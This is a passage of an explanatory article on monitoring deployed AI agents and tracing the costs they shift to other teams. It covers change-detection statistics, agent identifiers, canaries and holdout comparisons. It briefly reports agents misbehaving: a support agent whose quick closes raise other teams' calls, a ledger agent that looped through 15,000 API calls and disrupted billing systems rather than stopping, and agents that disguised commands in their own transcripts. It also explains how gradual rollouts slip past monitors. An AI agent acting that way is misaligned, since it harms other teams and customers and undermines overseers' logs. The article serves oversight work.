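|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,600 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 42,800 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 40,200 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 43,800 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 42,400 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 39,400 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 43,200 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 41,800 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 43,200 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 42,400 | 1.2 | 5.4 (alarm) |

No single week comes near 46,000 calls. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, also gives a formula for estimating the new average from the sum. S has been above zero for ten weeks, so the estimate is 40,000 + 2,000 × (0.5 + 5.4/10) = 42,080 calls. The start of those ten weeks gives a rough date for the change, which helps in finding its cause.

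In the comparison of the two rules below, the figures for the cumulative sum come from tables by SAS, a statistics software company, and the others follow from the normal distribution.

| Lasting rise in weekly calls | Average wait with a fixed threshold of 3 | Average wait with a cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 weeks | 931 weeks |
| 1,000 | 161 weeks | 38 weeks |
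| 2,000 | 44 weeks | 10.4 weeks |
| 4,000 | 6.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 6,000 | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1.0 week | 1.7 weeks |

The cumulative sum detects the agent's 2,000 calls more than four times as fast as the threshold, with fewer false alarms. At the firm's net loss of $3,000 a week, this reduces the average harm before the alarm from about $132,000 to $31,000. The threshold detects very large rises faster, so it is common to run both.

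According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, setting k to half the rise that the firm wants to catch, in standard deviations, gives the shortest detection time for that rise at a given false alarm rate. Lowering h from 5 to 4 cuts the average time to detect the agent's extra calls from 10.4 weeks to 8.4, but false alarms come every 335 weeks instead of every 931.

A firm usually knows when it launches an agent or changes an agent's instructions, so it can start S at 2.5 that week instead of zero. This cuts the average wait to about 6.4 weeks. In a version of the rule that watches for falls as well as rises, it makes false alarms only slightly more common, from one every 465 weeks to one every 430.

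All these times assume that weekly call counts are independent and normally distributed, with a known average and standard deviation. In practice, a scam or a fault in an app can raise calls for several weeks in a row, which will look like a lasting change in the cumulative sum. The firm also has to estimate the standard deviation, and a year of weekly figures typically gives an error of about 10%. If the firm's estimate is 1,800 calls when the true value is 2,000, the threshold drops to 45,400 calls and false alarms come every 288 weeks instead of every 741. The textbook chapter recommends setting wider limits to allow for this estimation error.

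### Counting the agent's customers separately

The phone team can detect the problem much sooner than ten weeks if it counts calls from customers the agent has just served. These calls rise from 1,000 a week to 3,000. If each of the 10,000 customers decides independently whether to phone, the normal count has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. The same 2,000 extra calls are now a rise of about 67 standard deviations, which is visible in the first weekly report.

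This would still work if the assumptions were badly wrong. If the count varied ten times as much as expected, the rise would still be almost seven standard deviations. If the firm could match only 40% of callers with their chats, the count would rise from 400 to 1,200, with a standard deviation of about 20. But the firm should divide the count by the number of requests, or the figure will rise whenever the agent takes on more work.

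Other receiving teams can narrow their figures in a similar way:

| Agent | Receiving team | Broad figure | Narrower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Phone team | All calls | Share of the agent's customers who phone within seven days |
| Sales agent | Warehouse | All overtime | Overtime spent on orders with a next-day promise |
| Coding agent | On-call engineers | All alerts | Alerts from services that the agent's changes call |
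| Clean-up agent | Users of shared storage | All failed builds | Builds that fail because a file is missing |

The narrower figures catch only harms that somebody anticipated. If the support agent mistakenly gives customers the sales desk's number, the phone team's figures won't show the resulting calls. A few broad figures are therefore worth keeping as well, with a cumulative sum to catch slow changes in them.

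### The cost of watching many metrics

If a firm watches 200 weekly series with a one-sided threshold of three standard deviations, it can expect 200 × 0.00135 × 52 ≈ 14 false alarms a year. The cumulative sum would give about 11.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to monitor fewer series. If the list of receiving teams yields eight series instead of 200, the threshold gives a false alarm about once every 21 months. But a firm with many agents may need hundreds of series, and somebody has to investigate each alarm.

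Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes informally as the share of alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each series, the firm calculates a p-value, the chance of a figure at least that high if nothing has changed. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with

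(rank / number of series) × target rate.

With 200 series and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.0010 for the second, 0.0015 for the third and so on. The firm finds the largest p-value within its limit, and investigates that series and every series with a smaller p-value. Suppose the five smallest are 0.00001, 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0019 and 0.0040, and the rest are well above their limits. The firm would investigate the first four series. A threshold of three standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.00135, would have caught only the first three.

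The procedure is more sensitive when several figures move at once, as they might if an agent affects several teams. If only one moves, it has to be about 3.3 standard deviations above average for the procedure to detect it.

With a target of 10%, the procedure has a 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a week when nothing has changed. This happens in about five weeks a year, compared with about 12 for the threshold. If an agent causes only one real problem that year, most of the year's alarms will therefore be false, even though the target is 10%. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) proposes rules for a continuing series of tests that can still detect very rare problems and allow for successive figures that are related.

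### Seasons and gradual rollouts

Suppose the phone team gets about 44,000 calls a week every December. That is two standard deviations above the yearly average, so the cumulative sum gains about 1.5 points a week and raises an alarm before New Year even without an agent. In a quiet summer with 38,000 calls a week, the agent's extra 2,000 would only bring the weekly total back to normal.

The firm can instead compare each week with the same week a year earlier. But both weeks vary by chance, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 2,800 calls. The agent's extra calls then amount to only 0.7 standard deviations, and the cumulative sum takes about 19 weeks to detect them instead of ten. Averaging several earlier years would help, but call patterns from five years ago may be out of date. The share of the agent's customers who phone probably varies less with the season, which is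 another advantage of the narrower figure.

A gradual rollout can also hide the harm if the firm keeps updating its baseline. Suppose the agent starts using quick closes on 5% of requests and adds another 5% each week for 20 weeks. Each step adds 100 calls a week, until there are 2,000 extra calls a week. If the firm compares each week with the average of the previous four, the difference is never more than 250 calls, or an eighth of a standard deviation. The alarm would probably never go off, and after the rollout the extra calls would be part of the baseline.

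The same thing can happen to a cumulative sum. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a detector kept updating its reference level with observations from after a change, so the reference drifted towards the new level and the sum stopped growing.

The firm should therefore fix its baseline before the launch and update it only when someone decides that the new level is acceptable. With a fixed baseline, the cumulative sum would typically trigger an alarm around the end of the 20-week rollout.

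The narrower count would again reveal the problem much sooner. In the first week, 5% of requests is 500 customers, and about 150 of them would phone instead of the usual 50. Chance variation is about seven calls, so the phone team could see the problem while 95% of requests were still unaffected.

Checking charts by eye is a poor substitute for such a rule. According to Airbnb, nearly a quarter of its teams used to expand experiments by hand, checking performance metrics at each step. These teams often missed harm that was statistically significant but not visually obvious.

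### Who receives the alarm

An alarm should go to someone in the receiving team, who can tell whether the figure is real or the result of a public holiday or a recording error. It should also go to someone who has authority over the agent but isn't judged on the same metric as the agent. Otherwise the warning could stall, as complaints about sales goals did at Wells Fargo. For the support agent, a head of customer service responsible for both teams would be a sensible choice.

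The firm can also decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. For example, the head of customer service might have two working days to explain the extra calls or switch off quick closes on difficult requests. An alarm doesn't prove that the agent caused the rise, but turning off one setting for a few days causes little disruption. The deadline should be much shorter for an agent that can do damage quickly.

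Companies seem to find this step hard. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers and tool websites. Thirty reported unclear responsibilities, isolated teams or missing skills as an obstacle to monitoring. Only ten offered a remedy, mostly simpler dashboards and documentation. How to divide responsibility between teams remains an open problem.

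### Published systems for monitoring agents

Most tools for monitoring agents record what the agent itself does. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) calls LangSmith the most widely adopted tool for tracing and debugging language model applications. LangSmith logs each model call's input, output and duration, and how much text the model processed. Such a log doesn't include later effects of the agent's actions, such as a phone call three days afterward.

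*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes a broader method that combines about 15 metrics into five scores, for efficiency, robustness, safety, user experience, and economic and environmental impact. The method measures how many standard deviations each metric is from its recent average. It raises an alarm if one score moves too far from a moving average, or if the combination of scores is unusual.

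The second test could be useful across teams. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how figures normally move together. For two figures that are a and b standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose support staff's chat hours and the number of phone calls usually rise together in busy weeks, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² is 2.5, below the limit of 9.2 that gives a 1% false alarm rate. If chat hours are 1.5 standard deviations below average and phone calls are 1.5 above, D² is 22.5. Neither change would set off an alarm alone, but together they suggest that work is moving from chats to phones. Shukla didn't test this use.

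Shukla tested the method on simulated agents that modernised software, checked data and drafted credit memos. When the simulation made agents drift from their goals, the method detected this after an average of 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. The false positive rate fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. These averages are from only ten runs, and the paper is inconsistent about how much faster the method is. The text reports a reduction of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across the types of problem, but the paper's figures for goal drift differ by 6.7 seconds.

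Shukla also collected 8,400 events over two weeks from a real assistant for office workers, but the paper gives no separate results for them. If the method tested every event at that volume and nearly all were normal, a false positive rate of 0.9% would mean about 38 false alarms a week. The paper reports a false positive rate of 7.5% at a setting that catches 95% of problems, which would mean more than 300 false alarms a week.

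Another weakness is that the moving average adapts to gradual harm. With Shukla's default settings, it would lag behind the 20-week rollout by at most 300 phone calls, far too few to trigger an alarm.

Newer work has similar limits. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulated 17 agents and made seven of them drift. Its monitor flagged all seven and none of the other ten. But the drifting agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a small change. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies a cumulative sum to networks of agents and adjusts the limit h to hold the long-run false alarm rate at a chosen level. Its guarantee for that rate assumes that no change has occurred. If the method keeps adjusting h after a lasting change, h could rise until the harm sets off few alarms.

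Better evidence that cumulative sums can speed up detection in AI systems comes from a different problem. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared ways to find the point at which a language model starts making things up. It set the detectors to the same false alarm rate, which matters because accepting more false alarms makes almost any detector faster. Adding up the evidence across tokens (words or word fragments), instead of judging each one separately, shortened the delay by an average of 4.5 tokens (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1).

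Neither Shukla's experiments nor the simulation in *Recursive Governance* used another department's records, and there appears to be no published test of an agent monitor that did. Tests on live systems are uncommon. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live use. Ten sources mentioned that linking technical metrics to business results is difficult, and three addressed the problem.

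Airbnb's guardrails are probably the closest precedent, because Airbnb designed them to catch harm to other teams and used them on real experiments. But the guardrails compare groups of users during a trial, and the published figures don't show how many harmful changes got through.

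## How to trace a cost back to the agent

Suppose the phone team's alarm goes off in the tenth week, and the head of customer service wants to know why calls have risen. The support agent could be the cause, but so could a price increase or a fault in the company's app.

Records can show which callers had just dealt with the agent. In the invented example, 3,000 of the agent's customers phone each week, but 1,000 of them would have phoned even without the quick closes. At $9 a call, counting all 3,000 puts the cost of quick closes at $27,000 a week, when the true figure is $18,000. To estimate how many would have phoned anyway, the firm has to compare these customers with similar ones who didn't get a quick close.

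### Attaching an identifier when the agent acts

The refund that failed because of an expired card appears in three teams' records as a closed request, a phone call and a repeated payment. The firm can link these entries by giving the agent an ID and the request a number, and copying both into every later entry about the refund. The person who answers the phone can then see that the agent closed a request about the same refund eleven days earlier.

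| Record | What to attach | What the firm can then count |
|---|---|---|
| Phone ticket | Agent's identifier and original request number | Calls that follow a chat with the agent |
| Code change | Agent, its version and the engineer who directed it | Incidents involving the agent's changes |
| Order or invoice | Agent and the delivery date it promised | Overtime on the agent's next-day orders |
| Complaint or legal claim | Number of the disputed conversation | Legal costs that follow the agent's answers |

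*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers and activity logs for agents, partly to help people track the "delayed and diffuse effects" of what agents do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what to log when one agent gives another a task, including the time, both agents' identities, the permissions used and the outcome. The log also includes a workflow number, which stays the same for the whole job, and a number for the step that started the current one. If the retailer's sales agent asked a separate booking agent to reserve a delivery van, staff could use these numbers to trace the van's invoice back to the sales agent.

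An identifier is of little use if nobody knows who owns the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available technology, describes a recommendation that organisations keep a registry with an "owner of record" for every identity they issue. It also helps to record the agent's version. If calls rise only after chats with the latest version, the firm can start by checking what changed in that version.

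### Why it is hard to reconstruct the link later

Many agents work under a person's account. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), the agent's actions then look exactly like that person's in every later log. Suppose an engineer's name is on 100 code changes in a month, and an agent made 60 of them. If one of the 100 brings down a database three weeks later, the engineer's memory may be the only evidence of whether the agent made it. Such details mattered in Amazon's dispute over its outages.

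*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a credential that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it. The log would then show that the agent made a change on an engineer's behalf. Both identities have to be recorded when the change is made, because no later search can separate the agent's actions from the engineer's if the system logged them under one user.

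Many companies don't do this yet. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents use people's identities, according to Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). 52% used identities designed for software, so some must have used more than one method. The alliance's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

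Other surveys found similar problems. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that in an Arkose Labs survey of 300 business leaders in February 2026, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (Okta, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the security chiefs surveyed could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were allowed to do. These surveys measure confidence, not success at tracing real incidents. Aembit, Okta and Arkose Labs sell security products and benefit when companies worry about agents.

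Even a complete log may be unreliable if the deploying team controls it. *Five Primitives* points out that the party whose behaviour a log documents usually also writes and stores it. At OpenAI, some agents disguised commands in their own transcripts. Copying the identifier into the phone team's tickets creates a second record that neither the agent nor its owner can easily change.

#### When the agent belongs to another company

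Tracing an agent is harder when it belongs to another company, because neither the victim nor the company that supplies the agent's language model has all the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them. The supplier has the account's logs but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm.

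One proposal is to plant a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. Suppose an unknown agent is overloading a shop's website with price checks. The shop, or an organisation acting for it, adds a made-up product code to a page and notes when the agent reads the page. An authorised body then asks model suppliers to search their logs for that code within a few minutes of that time, and a match identifies the account running the agent.

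In tests, exact codes gave near-perfect detection when the operator wasn't trying to hide. Canaries based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, are designed for operators who rewrite incoming text to remove such codes. An agent can't ignore these canaries without doing its task worse.

The method covers only agents that use a supplier's hosted model, and it needs that supplier's cooperation. The agent must also read the canary, so planting one after the agent has stopped doesn't work. A permanent identifier would avoid this, but standards are still under discussion. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes several sessions on the subject at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for. Inside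 a firm, logging every agent's actions could easily end up recording what each employee does all day.

### Comparing customers with and without the agent

The most reliable comparison uses random assignment, as in Alibaba's experiment and Airbnb's A/B tests. After launch, the firm can keep a small random holdout, a group that continues without the agent or, in this case, without its quick closes. Suppose the holdout is 500 of the 10,000 weekly requests (5%). About 50 of those 500 customers phone (10%), compared with 2,850 of the other 9,500 (30%). The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 1.4 points, so one week is enough to detect it. A harm of one point would take about eight weeks to reach twice its standard error. The support team gives up 5% of its savings, or $750 a week, while the holdout runs.

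When an agent can't be assigned customer by customer, a firm can introduce it at different sites on different dates, preferably in random order. If overtime jumps at each warehouse soon after the agent starts taking orders for that warehouse, a busy season is an unlikely explanation.

Analysts should compare each new site with sites that don't have the agent yet. Suppose the agent adds $1,000 to a warehouse's weekly overtime in its first month, $2,000 in its second and $3,000 in its third. One warehouse starts using the agent in January and another in March. Between February and March, weekly overtime rises by $1,000 at both, so comparing them would make the agent appear to have no effect.

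The firm can also switch the agent off for some weeks and on for others. If total calls vary by 2,000 a week and the agent adds 2,000, the firm needs about eight weeks of each for the difference to be twice its standard error. Customers may phone several days after a chat, so some calls in an "off" week result from chats the week before. Counting each call by the date of the original chat solves this and also makes the difference much easier to see. But switching the agent off for a week won't bring back customers who have left for good.

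#### Difference-in-differences

Often the firm wants an answer after it has already launched the agent at one site and not another. Suppose the retailer's sales agent takes orders for its northern warehouse but not for its southern one:

| Weekly overtime | Before the agent | After the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern warehouse (agent) | $8,000 | $14,600 | +$6,600 |
| Southern warehouse (no agent) | $6,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 |

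Comparing the north with its own past would blame the agent for $6,600, including any effect of the season. Comparing the two warehouses afterwards would blame it for $5,600, although the north already had more overtime. The difference-in-differences estimate allows for both problems by subtracting one change from the other:

(N₁ − N₀) − (S₁ − S₀) = $6,600 − $3,000 = $3,600.

N and S are overtime in the north and south, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The estimate is right only if, without the agent, overtime in the north would have risen by the same amount as in the south. Nobody can observe that, but the firm can check whether the two moved together in earlier years.

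The firm also has to decide what "moved together" means. Overtime in the south rose by half. If the season normally raises overtime by the same percentage everywhere, overtime in the north would have reached $12,000 without the agent, so the agent added only $2,600. Past seasons may show which meaning fits better.

#### When both groups share a phone queue

Difference-in-differences can fail badly when the agent also affects the comparison group. Suppose the support team uses quick closes for 5,000 customers and the old style for another 5,000, and all of them phone the same team:

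| | Quick closes | Old style |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average wait after | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Calls per 100 customers before | 10 | 10 |
| Calls per 100 customers after | 32 | 13 |

The extra calls make everyone wait six minutes longer. Since the wait rises equally in both groups, the estimated effect is zero, even though quick closes caused the whole increase.

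The estimate for calls is also too low. Some customers who got the old style give up in the longer queue and phone again, which adds three calls per 100 in that group. Subtracting these from the new-style group's 22 extra calls per 100 gives an estimate of 19 per 100, or 950 calls, but the true increase across both groups is 1,250. The estimate can instead be too high if an agent frees staff to give the comparison group better service, because that group's calls then fall.

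The firm can avoid this by comparing groups with separate queues, such as two countries with their own phone teams. If it has no such groups, it can switch quick closes on and off for everyone at once. Both options yield fewer independent observations, so the test takes longer. A large random holdout that shares the queue would give a more precise estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong.

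Comparisons also can't show whether an agent caused a particular event. They might show that its code changes raise outages from four a year to six, but not which two of the six they caused. To find the cause of a particular outage, the firm has to rely on records of what the agent did and which checks failed.

### AI computing bills are the easiest cost to trace

AI suppliers charge by the token, so they count the tokens in every call and bill an account for them. If the firm gives each call a cost tag such as "support agent", it can total the bill by agent and charge each team for its own use. The firm also doesn't need a comparison group to measure this cost, because a call that an agent never made would have cost nothing.

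Suppose the support agent handles 10,000 requests a week and uses 30,000 tokens per request, at $3 per million tokens. Those tokens cost $900 a week. The firm can know this figure almost to the cent, but the $18,000 in phone calls is uncertain until somebody matches records and runs a test.

Computing bills still surprise people. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive, Jenkins, whose agent ran up $1,000 in a weekend. Jenkins was near the top of the company's internal leaderboard of AI spending. Such a leaderboard shows each person's spending, but a high rank could mean waste or a lot of useful work.

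#### The $50,000 ledger agent

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes an agent that a global financial-services company used to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it used on the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. It made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000, or more than $800 a minute. No attacker was involved. Pogorelec (2026) also reported the case in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

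Churchill argues that a spending dashboard would have been too late, and that the agent needed a limit that the system checked before every call. Billing delays support this. On Amazon's cloud, an activity log records a call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). At $50,000 an hour, a loop that ran for a full day would cost $1.2 million. An alert based on the number of calls would arrive much sooner than one based on spending.

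The agent also had permission to change internal billing databases, and it disrupted live business transactions. Churchill's account doesn't say how much this cost the staff who repaired those transactions or any customers who had to wait. It may have been more than $50,000 or much less. A spending limit would have capped the computing bill but might not have prevented the disruption if the first few calls were enough to cause it.

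#### What a bill leaves out

A bill shows which account was charged, but it may not show which person or agent used the account. Criminals sometimes steal companies' access to language models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and InfoQ describes a $14,000 bill from stolen keys. A firm that saw only the total might blame its own agent. If several agents share an account without tags, the firm also can't tell which one ran up the bill.

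These individual cases don't show how common surprise bills are, but they suggest that to trace even the easiest costs, teams need to give each agent a separate identity.

### How traceable costs get too much attention

A finance department that can see the $900 but not the $18,000 will try to reduce the $900. Suppose it moves the support agent to a model that costs half as much. The computing bill falls by $450 a week, and the saving appears in the next report. But if the cheaper model's answers make 50 more customers phone each week, the extra calls cost $450 and cancel out the saving.

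Nobody would notice 50 extra calls among the phone team's usual 40,000. Even the number of calls from the agent's own customers normally varies by about 46 from week to week. The firm could therefore make a series of such changes, each with a documented saving and an undocumented cost at least as large.

A coding agent that runs every test and rereads its own work uses more tokens than one that stops early. Skipping those steps lowers the token bill, but reviewers and on-call engineers may spend more unrecorded hours finding the agent's mistakes.

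A firm still has reason to control its computing bills, as the ledger agent shows. But before cutting them, it can roughly estimate the other costs in dollars. Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour costs $15, enough to buy five million tokens at the price above.

### What to do once the cause is clear

The firm usually needs to stop the harm before it decides who pays. Stopping it is easier when the agent has its own credential. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, compares this to the theft of a laptop, when the IT department can cancel one employee's access without affecting anyone else. If an agent shares an account with payroll software, cancelling the account could also stop the payroll.

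Someone also needs the authority to pause the setting that is causing trouble. Responsibility for agents' identity and access is often fragmented, and Aembit reports that security teams lead in only 28% of organisations. In Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 39% of respondents reported only logging and after-the-fact monitoring for sensitive actions, which can help explain a harm but can't prevent it. A sensible division is to let the affected team pause the setting and have a manager responsible for both teams decide when to restart it. The affected team shouldn't make that decision because it has little reason to care about the savings lost during a pause.

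The receiving team has usually already been harmed by the time anyone finds the cause. Charging the deploying team for past months can't undo the harm, though it can correct an unfair appraisal of the receiving team's manager. Charging for future costs is more useful, because the deploying team can still avoid them.

When the victim is outside the firm, a court or a contract may determine who pays. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal entity for AI agents, called an A-corp, whose actions would carry a cryptographic signature. Investigators could trace the signature to the A-corp and the person behind it to find out who authorised an action, but a court might still need evidence that the action caused the loss.

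#### How a charge can backfire

A badly designed charge can make a team give up useful work. If the firm charged the support team $1.80 for every quick close, the average cost of the phone calls it adds, the team would lose money on each one, because a quick close saves it only $1.50. The team would stop using quick closes, even on the simplest requests, where they benefit the firm. If the firm instead charged $9 for each extra call, the team would have a reason to keep the worthwhile quick closes.

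If the firm charged the support team for every call from the agent's customers, the team would pay $9,000 a week for the 1,000 calls that would have happened anyway, so it might try to pass difficult customers to another team. The firm needs the comparison with a holdout to charge only for the extra calls.

Once money depends on the evidence, the deploying team also has a reason to weaken it. It could leave tags off some calls or let an agent work under an employee's account, either of which might look like carelessness. It could send dissatisfied customers to a web form whose costs nobody charges back. It could also neglect customers in the holdout group, so that more of them phone and the agent looks better by comparison.

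The firm can make this harder by having its finance department choose the holdout and check the service the holdout receives, and by having the systems that agents use reject untagged calls. It could also charge a team less for costs the team reports itself. Halving the charge for the first three months, for example, would give the support manager a reason to tell the phone team about the quick closes before the alarm goes off.
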